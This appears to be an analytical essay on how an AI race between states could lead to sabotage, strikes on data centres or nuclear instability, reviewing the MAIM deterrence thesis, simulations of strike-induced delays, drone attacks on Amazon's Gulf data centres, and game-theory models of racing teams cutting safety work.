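It is unclear whether AI will shorten or lengthen the life of secret access overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI might affect attack, defence and the character of cyber conflict, and concludes that no single answer covers all of them.

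Normally a state loses its ways into enemy networks one at a time and can replace them. But if the leader were about to use a much better model to inspect all its important systems, the trailing power might expect to lose most of its access in the same month. It would then have a deadline for using that access and little hope of replacing it. This is the situation in the bottom row of the table.

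Even so, states do hold valuable access without using it. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the American government links to China, got into computer systems used to treat water and distribute power in the United States. Aspen Digital notes that defenders identified the group before large-scale damage or outages occurred. The hackers could have caused major disruption earlier but did not, despite the risk of discovery. This is a single case, and nobody knows whether they expected to be discovered. The United States and China were also not at war, and Beijing might have viewed the access very differently if it had expected an American attack that week.

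### A brief lead in hacking

A trailing power might also overtake the leader for a few months in cyberattack alone, perhaps because its newest model finds flaws that the leader's defenders miss. The trailing power would know that this advantage was temporary.

The obvious way to use such a lead is to break into as many networks as possible and stay there undetected. That access could outlast the lead itself. The trailing power therefore has a strong reason to deploy the model early, but it can keep much of the benefit without damaging anything. It has reason to do damage only if it expects the leader's improved defences to remove existing intruders as well as keep out new ones.

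This behaviour could still help start a war. A leading state that finds intruders in the power systems of its data centres can't easily tell whether they are there as insurance or are about to cause a blackout. It will think an attack is more likely than before, and may decide to strike before the intruders do.

### One site, or a model with nowhere to run

AI computing is concentrated enough to worry a state. The 86 sites covered by Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

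China doesn't seem to have a single data centre whose loss would end its AI program. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Inner Mongolian campus has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. They think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed it. The greatest concentration is in the United States, where Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power as the Huawei campus. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about two million, of which the Huawei campus has about 4 percent. These figures are rough, since the number of smuggled chips could be less than half or more than twice the estimate.

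A Chinese government determined to catch up might put most of its best chips in one place to train one very large model, and the site would be an inviting target. The government would want to finish training quickly and move the weights elsewhere. It would have reason to attack only if doing so could stop the strike on the site, and for the reasons already given, an attack on the leader's data centres would rarely do that. Protecting or hiding the site would give it even less reason to attack the leader. Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the leader's AI industry more resilient too, partly to avoid conflict.

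Finally, a state may have finished an excellent model but expect to lose the hardware that runs it. If it has six weeks left, it should spend them on work whose results will survive, such as software, chip designs, scientific discoveries or fixes to its own computer security. It can store all of these on the same hard drives as the weights. This gives the state a strong reason to deploy the model early and on a large scale.

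A model comes closest to a missile if it is best at breaking into networks. Its owner may then want to use it against the leader before losing the chips needed to run thousands of copies at once. But the leader would have to destroy almost all of the owner's chips to take the model away completely. A single copy of a large model can run on a few dozen chips, and if China had the equivalent of two million H100s and lost 90 percent of them, it would still have 200,000.

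## What an attack on the leader's AI program would gain

A trailing power that attacked the leader's AI program would gain time. The leader would still have its scientists and its reasons for wanting advanced AI, so it would eventually start again. Whether the delay is worth a war depends on how long it would last and what the trailing power could do in that time.

The best-known argument that states will launch such attacks comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. They named their thesis Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because neither would survive. It makes four claims:

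1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone.
2. AI projects are much easier to damage than to protect.
3. States will therefore sabotage any rival that bids for dominance, starting with covert interference in training runs and moving up to open attacks on data centres if necessary.
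4. Governments can foresee this, so they will not make the bid.

If all four are true, the leader holds back, so the trailing power rarely has to attack. The danger arises when the trailing power means to carry out its threat but the leader thinks it is bluffing.

Oscar Delaney, who reviewed the debate for IAPS, estimated the probability of each step in a similar chain of claims. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to become almost powerless if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would mount attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Together, these figures give a 42 percent chance of the attacks and about a 25 percent chance of the whole chain. Burdette and Demelash judged the risk to be low, but they were estimating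 the chance of war, while Delaney also counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage. His figures are one analyst's guesses, and they depend a good deal on whether an attack could cause six months' delay.

### Whether a lead would be worth fighting over

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney, who was already a critic of the thesis, share the earlier doubts that any country would gain a decisive lead, since rivals might keep pace or steal the leading model. They add that a government would have to be very sure of the danger before acting, because most of the world sees training a model as ordinary business and a missile attack on a data centre as an outrage.

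Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, later answered his critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They accept that China was only months behind at the time, but think an intelligence explosion could quickly widen the gap. They use the term "intelligence recursion" for the stage at which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They also expect attitudes to sabotage to change once officials understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Stokes's proposal, which appeared about seventeen months after the MAIM thesis, suggests that some analysts' attitudes are already changing.

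### Whether the threat would stop the leader

The leading state might believe the threat of attack and race anyway. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary responding to the thesis, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a country that halts its own AI development faces "essentially the same costs" as one that suffers an attack, because both lose the program (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja).

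Suppose the leader thinks it has a 30 percent chance of finishing its superintelligence despite sabotage. If it continues and fails, it ends up roughly where it would have been if it had stopped, without a superintelligence. The threat of sabotage can therefore persuade it to stop only if it would lose something besides the program in an attack.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its attempt will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that even success would leave it worse off. Sabotage aimed only at AI is a form of denial, and Abecassis doubts that it can do more than delay a determined rival. A belief that superintelligence will decide who dominates the world could make the trailing power desperate enough to attack, but it would also make the leader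 determined to carry on. To deter the leader, the trailing power would then have to threaten things other than the AI program, and a dispute over data centres could become a general war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop the leader. The leader has to spend money and effort protecting its program, which slows it down. Mild early attacks show that worse ones may follow. Threats aimed specifically at intelligence recursion might also steer developers towards safer methods. If the leader presses on, they write, its rivals "could then justifiably consider sober next steps."

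They also argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted MAIM. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr repeats the RAND critics' warning about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both sides watch each other almost to the point of paranoia. He also sees a reason for a threatened leader to speed up, because it may be able to prevent an attack if it reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks.

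### How long a strike would delay the leader

Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A simulation published in 2026 puts the number of targets at several dozen, although each might need more than one hit. It also estimates how long physical attacks on computing capacity would delay either country. People on both sides of the debate had mostly had to guess this before.

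The simulation sets a goal for the country under attack, such as AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers, or superintelligence. It expresses the goal as an amount of effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips. If a new method halves the computing needed for the same result, every chip counts double. The simulation then uses published forecasts to project how fast chips will grow in number and methods will improve. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's AI computing power and falls to 9 percent by the time of the strike, because the simulation assumes that the United States partly closes off imports, smuggling and remote access. Finally, the simulation removes some of the victim's compute and compares the new date for reaching the goal with the original one.

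The paper compared attacks that differed in the share of compute destroyed, whether they also hit chip production, whether they were repeated, and whether the victim pooled its remaining compute. Attacks on the largest data centres alone made little difference to the timeline, even when they destroyed 90 percent of a country's existing compute. Attacks on chip production alone produced a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if they came early. Combining the two didn't raise the peak much, though it kept the attack effective for longer. The longest delays came from a campaign that went on to destroy 90 percent of new compute every month.

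The author suggests treating such attacks as delaying superintelligence by roughly one to five years. In the author's analysis, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years.

A simpler calculation helps explain the pattern. Suppose the leader's stock of chips doubles every nine months, and an attack destroys 90 percent of it but leaves chip production untouched. New production would replace the lost chips in about eight months. If the attack instead stopped production, the leader would keep its existing chips but get no more until production resumed.

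| Attack | Delay if the leader already has enough chips | Delay if it needs four times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys 90% of its chips | 8 months | 3 months |
| Stops chip production for two years | None | 24 months |
| Does both | 32 months | 27 months |

These figures are based on production resuming at the same rate as when it stopped, and they don't account for better methods, which would shorten the delays. Destroying chips matters most when the leader is almost finished, because it has little time to replace them. If the leader still has a long way to go, stopping production matters most.

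#### What the victim can do afterwards

The victim can also shift its remaining chips toward research. In the simulation, the government can give the country's leading AI company nine-tenths of the surviving compute and of any compute added later. The company then uses all of it for research, whereas before the attack it spent over a third of its compute on serving customers.

Suppose that company normally has a fifth of the country's compute and gets nine-tenths of whatever survives an attack. If the attack destroys 80 percent of the country's compute, the company ends up with 18 percent of the original total, almost as much as before. If the attack destroys only half, the company ends up with 45 percent, more than twice what it started with.

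The simulation produced similar results. Pooling nearly cancelled the effect of a combined attack on data centres and chip production. After an attack on chip production alone, pooling could leave the leading company with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. A trailing power that attacked too weakly might therefore speed up the program it was trying to stop.

#### How far to trust the estimates

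Several assumptions may make the delays look too short. The victim keeps building data centres on its original schedule, although private investors and insurers might abandon sites that a foreign power was bombing. The author acknowledges this and notes that the government might have to provide the money. Pooling happens in the same month as the attack, but moving work between companies with different equipment would probably take longer. The simulation also covers only attacks on compute, so it doesn't measure the effect of losing researchers.

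The results also depend on an intelligence explosion, which lets a country make up for lost chips with better methods. If methods improved more slowly, a strike could delay the leader longer. But superintelligence would probably also be further off, so the trailing power would have less reason to attack.

The estimates could also be too high or too low because data on China's compute are sparse. In addition, the simulation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computing at every scale, which may not be true of much larger models. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of attack than for predicting how long an attack would delay a program. They suggest that a government hoping to stop a rival permanently would have to keep attacking for years.

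### Why the evidence comes late

According to the simulation, a strike works best early, when the attacker has fewer sites to hit and most of the chips the leader will need don't exist yet. But that is also when a government has the least evidence that the leader is close to superintelligence, or that superintelligence is possible at all. By the time AI is clearly powerful enough to frighten the leader's rivals, the leader may have installed most of the chips it needs. Attacking chip production would then gain little, and the trailing power would have to consider attacking data centres on the leader's soil.

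In the earlier worked example, the trailing power had reason to fight only if it was more than two-thirds sure that a sudden shift was coming. A government might be only 20 percent sure while an attack could still gain it several years, and by the time it was 80 percent sure, an attack might gain it far less. The evidence may never be strong enough while an attack is still worth making.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic. They say most projections put months or years between the start of an intelligence recursion and superintelligence, leaving rivals plenty of time to respond. Even if they are right, the simulation suggests that the response would mostly postpone the problem.

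The speed of progress matters in another way too. IAPS notes that a very fast takeoff might surprise China before it could react, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in "a thousand incremental steps", over a longer period than many people think and at different times in different fields. If so, a trailing power could wait indefinitely for a clear reason to strike. (Detecting a rival's progress is a problem in itself, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues.)

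### Why China would gain less than the United States

The simulation's author considers an American strike on China's AI program very difficult and a Chinese strike on America's close to impossible. The United States has several times as much compute, so China would have to destroy many more sites. China's armed forces are also much less able than America's to fight far from home.

An attack on the American supply chain would also hurt China, because its developers rely heavily on Nvidia chips, bought legally or smuggled, and would lose some of them. American retaliation could then do far more damage to China's smaller program.

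Suppose the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 14. China destroys 30 percent of the American total, leaving 52.5 units, and the United States destroys 80 percent of China's, leaving 2.8. The United States goes from having about five times as much compute as China to having nearly nineteen times as much. China has delayed its own superintelligence by more than it has delayed America's.

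A delay might still be useful if China could use it to negotiate limits on AI, but the attack would make those negotiations harder by giving Americans a new reason to see China as a threat. The simulation's author expects the victim to move its AI work into protected facilities under military or intelligence oversight. If the United States still won the race, it would be less inclined to treat China generously.

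The author thinks Chinese leaders would seriously consider open force only if three conditions held. They would need convincing evidence, perhaps from spies, that the United States was on the verge of superintelligence. They would have to believe that the United States could and would use it to overpower China. And they would have to think the risk of a world war or nuclear war was low enough to accept. A small attack that gained China several years would be the most tempting, since China could present it as limited and offer to negotiate, but the simulation found no such attack.

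A country that has already dropped out of the race might weigh an attack differently. IAPS suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a rival's AI because it can't otherwise compete. Russia would also have little AI of its own to lose in retaliation. China's AI program gives it a better option than attacking, and also something valuable that the United States could destroy in response.

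### What happened to Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Iran's attacks on Amazon show what drones can do to ordinary commercial data centres. They came a few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. Haranas reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

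The outage lasted much longer than the attacks. When Amazon announced in mid-September that some sites were beyond recovery, it was still trying to restore two others in the Emirates, according to Geo News. It said it was replacing damaged equipment and would give an update in the coming months, but set no date for full service.

Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that this protection is limited when an attacker physically damages several sites in the same region.

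This supports the claim that data centres are vulnerable, but Amazon, which owned them, was hardly crippled. Haranas reports that the company committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure. A few weeks before the September announcement, it unveiled plans for a $6 billion campus in Louisiana, its third in the state. A large developer with sites in many places can suffer a serious local loss and still grow, much as the simulation assumes.

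The Gulf sites are only partly comparable to the sites where the leading AI companies train their models. They served ordinary cloud customers, and nothing in the reports suggests that losing them slowed frontier AI research. Iran was already at war when it attacked them, so the attacks reveal little about how the United States would respond to a similar strike in peacetime.

The attacks have encouraged at least one government to think about better protection. The Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that developers could easily bury the largest AI sites, because these sites take up so much space and give off so much heat.

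### Covert sabotage and open force

A trailing power that wanted to slow the leader without starting a war would probably begin with covert sabotage. IAPS expects China to do this, partly because cyberattacks, unlike missile strikes on civilian AI projects, are already a normal part of international rivalry.

Covert sabotage usually gains less time. Abecassis notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference early and restore a clean copy. Malware that destroys equipment has limits too. He estimates that even Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI chips vary in type and belong to many companies, and their owners can cut the power when they see an attack spreading.

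Abecassis has also seen participants playing the two countries sabotage each other in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis. Covert attacks commonly slowed both programs, but no attack he had seen, covert or open, halted AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small. The victim of a real campaign would also fix the flaws the attackers used, isolate its most important computers and screen its staff more carefully.

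The main advantage of covert sabotage over a missile strike is that the attacker can plausibly deny it. Investigators may not be able to tell an accident from an attack or identify who was responsible, especially if, as Wildeford and Delaney suggest, AI can imitate another country's methods. But secrecy also makes sabotage a poor way to communicate. A leader that blames a software bug for a failed training run won't know that its rival wants it to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the general risk of sabotage can deter a leader even if it never finds out who is responsible, but the leader must at least suspect sabotage.

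The leader would also find it harder to justify retaliation for covert sabotage, and might settle for better security and some sabotage of its own. But Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The leader might see little difference between an open attack and a cyberattack that blacked out a city along with a data centre.

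Even mild retaliation can undo what a trailing power gains from sabotage. Suppose the leader needs 24 months to reach superintelligence and the trailing power needs 32. If the trailing power's sabotage cuts the leader's pace by a quarter, both will take 32 months. But if the leader then cuts the trailing power's pace by a quarter too, the trailing power will take almost 43 months, and the gap will grow from the original 8 months to nearly 11. The trailing power could catch up this way only if it were consistently better at sabotage than a rival with better AI.

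## How nuclear weapons change the trailing power's choice

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either would risk far more than its AI program by attacking the other. As long as the leader has second-strike capability, a trailing power can't be sure that a fight over data centres will stay limited to them. IAPS notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack as more serious than the attacker intended.

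The trailing power's own second-strike capability reduces its incentive to strike first for a different reason, which is that it can survive coming second. Fearon, the theorist of bargaining and war, argues this in the RAND collection on the AGI race, using the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now North Korea can deter an invasion by itself, and the United States hasn't forced it to disarm despite having a far larger arsenal.

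Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Economic growth from AGI would make a leader stronger, but a rival fighting for its survival could still win by accepting more risk.

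In the earlier worked example, the trailing power expected nothing after the first period, so waiting was worth only 1 and it went to war because fighting was worth 1.3. Suppose its nuclear weapons guarantee it a fifth of the prize in each of the three remaining periods. Waiting could then be worth up to 1.6, and the trailing power would have no reason to fight even if a nuclear war were no more destructive than the war in the example, when in fact it would be far more destructive.

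Nuclear weapons protect only what a state would plausibly risk nuclear war to defend. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They expect a country that loses the AI race to keep its own territory but lose much of its influence abroad. China might feel safe from conquest and still fear losing any chance of controlling Taiwan.

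### If AI seemed able to disarm a nuclear power

The pressure to use weapons before losing them applies most directly to nuclear missiles. It would return if a trailing power believed that the leader's AI could soon help destroy its missiles. Launching first wouldn't save the country, because the leader's surviving forces would retaliate. The greater danger is probably that the trailing power would prepare to launch on warning and then fire in response to a false alarm.

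*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the AGI race, gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. If the strike costs I, succeeds with probability p and brings destruction D on the attacker when it fails, the value of success must be more than

(I + (1 − p) × D) ÷ p.

If I is 10 and D is 1,000, a first strike with a 50 percent chance of success makes sense only if success is worth more than 1,020. That threshold falls to about 122 at a 90 percent chance and about 20 at 99 percent. An AI system that greatly improved the attacker's odds could therefore make a first strike tempting over much smaller stakes.

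The paper argues that an AGI race is more dangerous than a nuclear standoff because the loser has no second strike. But the loser lacks a second strike only if AGI can defeat its nuclear weapons, which is the point in dispute.

A trailing power that expected to lose its deterrent would also have a new reason to attack the leader's AI program while its own missiles still offered some protection. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists sabotage of training runs among the trailing power's options, along with building more nuclear weapons and seeking a treaty. Sabotage would have to come before the leader had trained the AI that gave it the advantage.

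### Whether AI could do it

An attacker could try to destroy all of a state's nuclear weapons at once, cut the links between its government and its nuclear forces, or shoot down whatever the state launched in return. Fearon doubts that AGI would make any of these reliable. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reach a similar conclusion on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Pimpale disagrees, arguing that such attacks are physically possible but have always been too expensive, and that AI could make them affordable by the mid-2030s.

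#### Submarines

Submarines can stay underwater for months, and seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers rely mainly on sound. But the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. Pimpale proposes adding satellites with lasers, which in clear weather might detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Satellites would detect each submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

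Winter-Levy replies that watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which can't stay at sea for long. A navy can also create false targets by playing submarine recordings underwater. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home, where they are easier to protect. Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries could even put submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Lake Qinghai in China.

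An attacker has to find and destroy all of a state's missile submarines, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. If ten are at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 percent.

The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But according to Winter-Levy, the Navy never tracked them well enough to make a disarming strike possible.

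#### Mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to finding these trucks, because satellites and other sensors already collect more data than analysts can examine. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives the United States pictures for training an AI system to recognise them.

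An attacker doesn't need a launcher's exact position if it can use nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area the launcher could be in. If a truck carrying a launcher travels at 60 kilometres an hour and was last seen half an hour ago, that area is about 2,800 square kilometres, assuming roads don't restrict the truck. If it was last seen five minutes ago, the area is only about 80 square kilometres.

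The defender has cheap ways to respond. Lalwani suggests covering roads with netting and building decoy trucks. Driving the missile trucks twice as fast would quadruple the area where they could be. In a crisis, the defender might also shoot down satellites to open gaps in coverage, although the leader could easily take this for the start of a war. Mobile missiles still look more exposed to AI than submarines, because the attacker can see through air much better than through water.

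#### Missile defence

A missile fired between the United States and China travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrives in about half an hour. Defenders have to track it, tell it apart from decoys and hit it, possibly while hundreds of others are on their way. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal as large as Russia's.

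Pimpale thinks AI could change the economics of missile defence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can afford to overwhelm the defence. If the interceptor costs $100,000, the defender has the advantage. Much of the cost of aerospace equipment comes from engineering, paperwork and testing, which AI might do cheaply. But the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold in Pimpale's example, while the article forecasts savings of about tenfold. A tenfold fall would make an interceptor as expensive as a missile, and the attacker could regain the advantage by adding cheap decoys.

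Fearon considers perfect missile defence even harder than a perfect first strike. Missiles that change course unpredictably could evade defences, and the trailing power could avoid them by smuggling bombs into the leading power's cities or sending bombs by sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. A large defence system would also take years to build, and the trailing power would see it being built and have time to prepare.

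#### Command networks

Cyberattacks on command networks are the hardest threat to judge. A government needs these networks to detect an attack, consult its advisers and send orders. Winter-Levy and Lalwani count more than 150 separate systems in the American network and think it almost certainly has flaws. An attacker that delayed the victim's orders might gain time to hunt for its submarines and trucks.

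States can make their most important systems harder to reach by disconnecting them from outside networks. For messages that must go by radio, Fearon suggests code tables printed on paper. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Retaliation may not need an order from the capital. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if a nuclear attack seems to have destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

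A hacker who breaks into a nuclear network also has to stay undetected, and discovery could cause a nuclear crisis. Even Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to take over an early-warning system outright, and expects it to cause confusion or delay instead.

### The problem of an attack nobody can rehearse

An attacker would have to overcome all these defences within minutes, without ever having tried the whole plan. It can't practise on the enemy's submarines or test malware on the enemy's command network without risking war. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps all have to work. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons.

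The main objection is that superintelligence might find methods nobody has imagined. Goldstein and Salib report a suggestion by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that it could locate a rival's weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about such methods to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, there is no useful way to plan for it. He also identifies limits that intelligence alone can't remove, such as the impossibility of knowing in advance which route a general will choose by tossing a coin in private.

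That answer is fairly persuasive if the defender has time to adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. A trailing power could put up netting much sooner, but it would first have to notice the danger. Winter-Levy points out that rivals can see new satellites and interceptors but may not know that the leader has become much better at analysing pictures it already had. A rapid advance in AI could therefore leave the trailing power vulnerable for a time.

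Experts also disagree about how complete a first strike would have to be. If a trailing power has 300 warheads and an attack destroys 95 percent of them, 15 remain. Most academic theorists think 15 would be enough to deter the leader, but American policy has long treated limiting the damage from a nuclear war as worthwhile. A trailing power therefore can't be certain that the leader would strike only if it expected to destroy every warhead.

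### When the fear is false

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the mere impression that a rival can locate a state's weapons could undermine deterrence. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI improves its chances of success. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first, which could push a government to strike. Soviet leaders misjudged this danger in the early 1980s, when they looked for signs of a Western attack.

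Steps to protect a deterrent can make an accident more likely. A government might give junior officers the authority to launch missiles in case its leaders die, or build a system that launches them automatically. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal particularly to weaker states that are losing ground. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a 2022 North Korean statement that an attack endangering the country's nuclear command system would trigger a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately".

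Uncertainty can also make a state more cautious. AI can create decoys and false signals as well as detect them, and a government that distrusts its intelligence about the enemy has less reason to risk a first strike. This uncertainty does more to restrain a leading power planning an attack than to calm a trailing power that thinks one has begun.

### Whether one nuclear power would attack another over AI

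Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they allow that either might risk nuclear war rather than let the other gain a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, blockaded the island and demanded their removal. The Soviet Union withdrew them after a standoff.

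The Cuban missile crisis shows that a government may accept a frightening risk to stop a shift in power. It is weaker evidence that a government would attack, because President John Kennedy chose a blockade over air strikes. A trailing AI power might likewise begin with threats, a military alert or pressure elsewhere, hoping the leading state would back down first.

Such a crisis over AI would be harder to settle. American planes photographed the missiles in Cuba and could later check that they were leaving, but a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show the model inside it. The stakes are also less clear. Winter-Levy observes that governments know what a nuclear war would look like, whereas nobody knows how bad losing an AI race would be. That should make most leaders reluctant to risk nuclear war to avoid losing the race.

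### Trailing states without nuclear weapons

A state without nuclear weapons has more to fear from losing the AI race. Its ability to resist an invasion depends on soldiers, equipment and allies, and AI could quickly make the leader's forces much stronger. Fearon mentions that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory it disputed with Armenia.

But such a state is also in a worse position to attack, because the leader could retaliate without fearing a nuclear response. An open strike would make sense only if the state expected to lose its independence anyway. Covert sabotage would be less dangerous, though the leader might still trace it. For most of these states, a nuclear-armed ally offers better protection than an attack, provided the ally would take the risk for them.

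A trailing state without nuclear weapons could try to build them, but that could provoke the attack it feared. If it approached AGI, it would also be an easier target than a nuclear-armed rival, because a leader guarding its monopoly would have less to fear from attacking it.

A country without nuclear weapons can also frighten one that has them. South Korea already plans to use conventional weapons against North Korea's nuclear forces. If it obtained much better AI for tracking and targeting, a scenario raised in the Modern War Institute article, North Korea might feel pressure to launch early.

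## Racing faster and cutting safety work instead of attacking

A trailing power that fears what the leader may do with its AI can speed up its own AI development. This costs far less than a war, and the country keeps whatever it builds. But it may skip safety tests to save time. Economists and game theorists have modelled how a developer's position in a race affects the risks it takes, and they disagree about whether the leader or the laggard is likely to be more careless.

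### How a close second makes the leader careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, everyone suffers a disaster.

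The other important variable is enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the enmity if a rival succeeds. With enmity at its maximum of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

When every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable one always wins, but a close rival forces it to take risks. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the second team can match its score by cutting its own safety to 0.5. Winning that way is worth 0.5 to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the second team makes the cut. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.6. The second team would then have to cut its safety to 0.3 to compete, and would gain nothing by doing so. In general,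 the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If its lead shrank to 0.1, its safety level would fall to 0.2.

The laggard in this version never wins or causes a disaster, and it does harm only by being close to the leader. But when a team knows its own capability and not its rivals', it gives up more safety the weaker it is. With two teams and enmity at 1, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with half that capability chooses 0.2.

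The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Range of capability | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer. So does a wider range of capability, because skill then counts for more than recklessness. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information makes the race more dangerous. For two governments trying to avoid a war, both secrecy and openness therefore carry risks. Secrecy about AI programs can lead to an attack based on suspicion alone, as Debs and Monteiro argued about weapons programs in general, but openness may tempt a state with a narrow lead to cut its safety work.

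### When the laggard gambles

In that model, each team chooses its safety level once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two states learn as they go. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The more powerful the deployed version relative to the state's knowledge, the greater the chance of a disaster that harms both states. The outcome depends on how much each state knows, how much performance it must give up for safety, and how hostile the two are.

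A simplified calculation shows why a laggard might gamble. In this example, it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 50 percent chance of losing anyway. The harm from a disaster is set at 1, and the harm from losing equals the enmity. The expected harm is the full enmity if the laggard waits and 0.2 plus half the enmity if it gambles, so it should gamble if enmity is above 0.4. If it is further behind and has only a 5 percent chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, it should gamble only if enmity is above 0.8.

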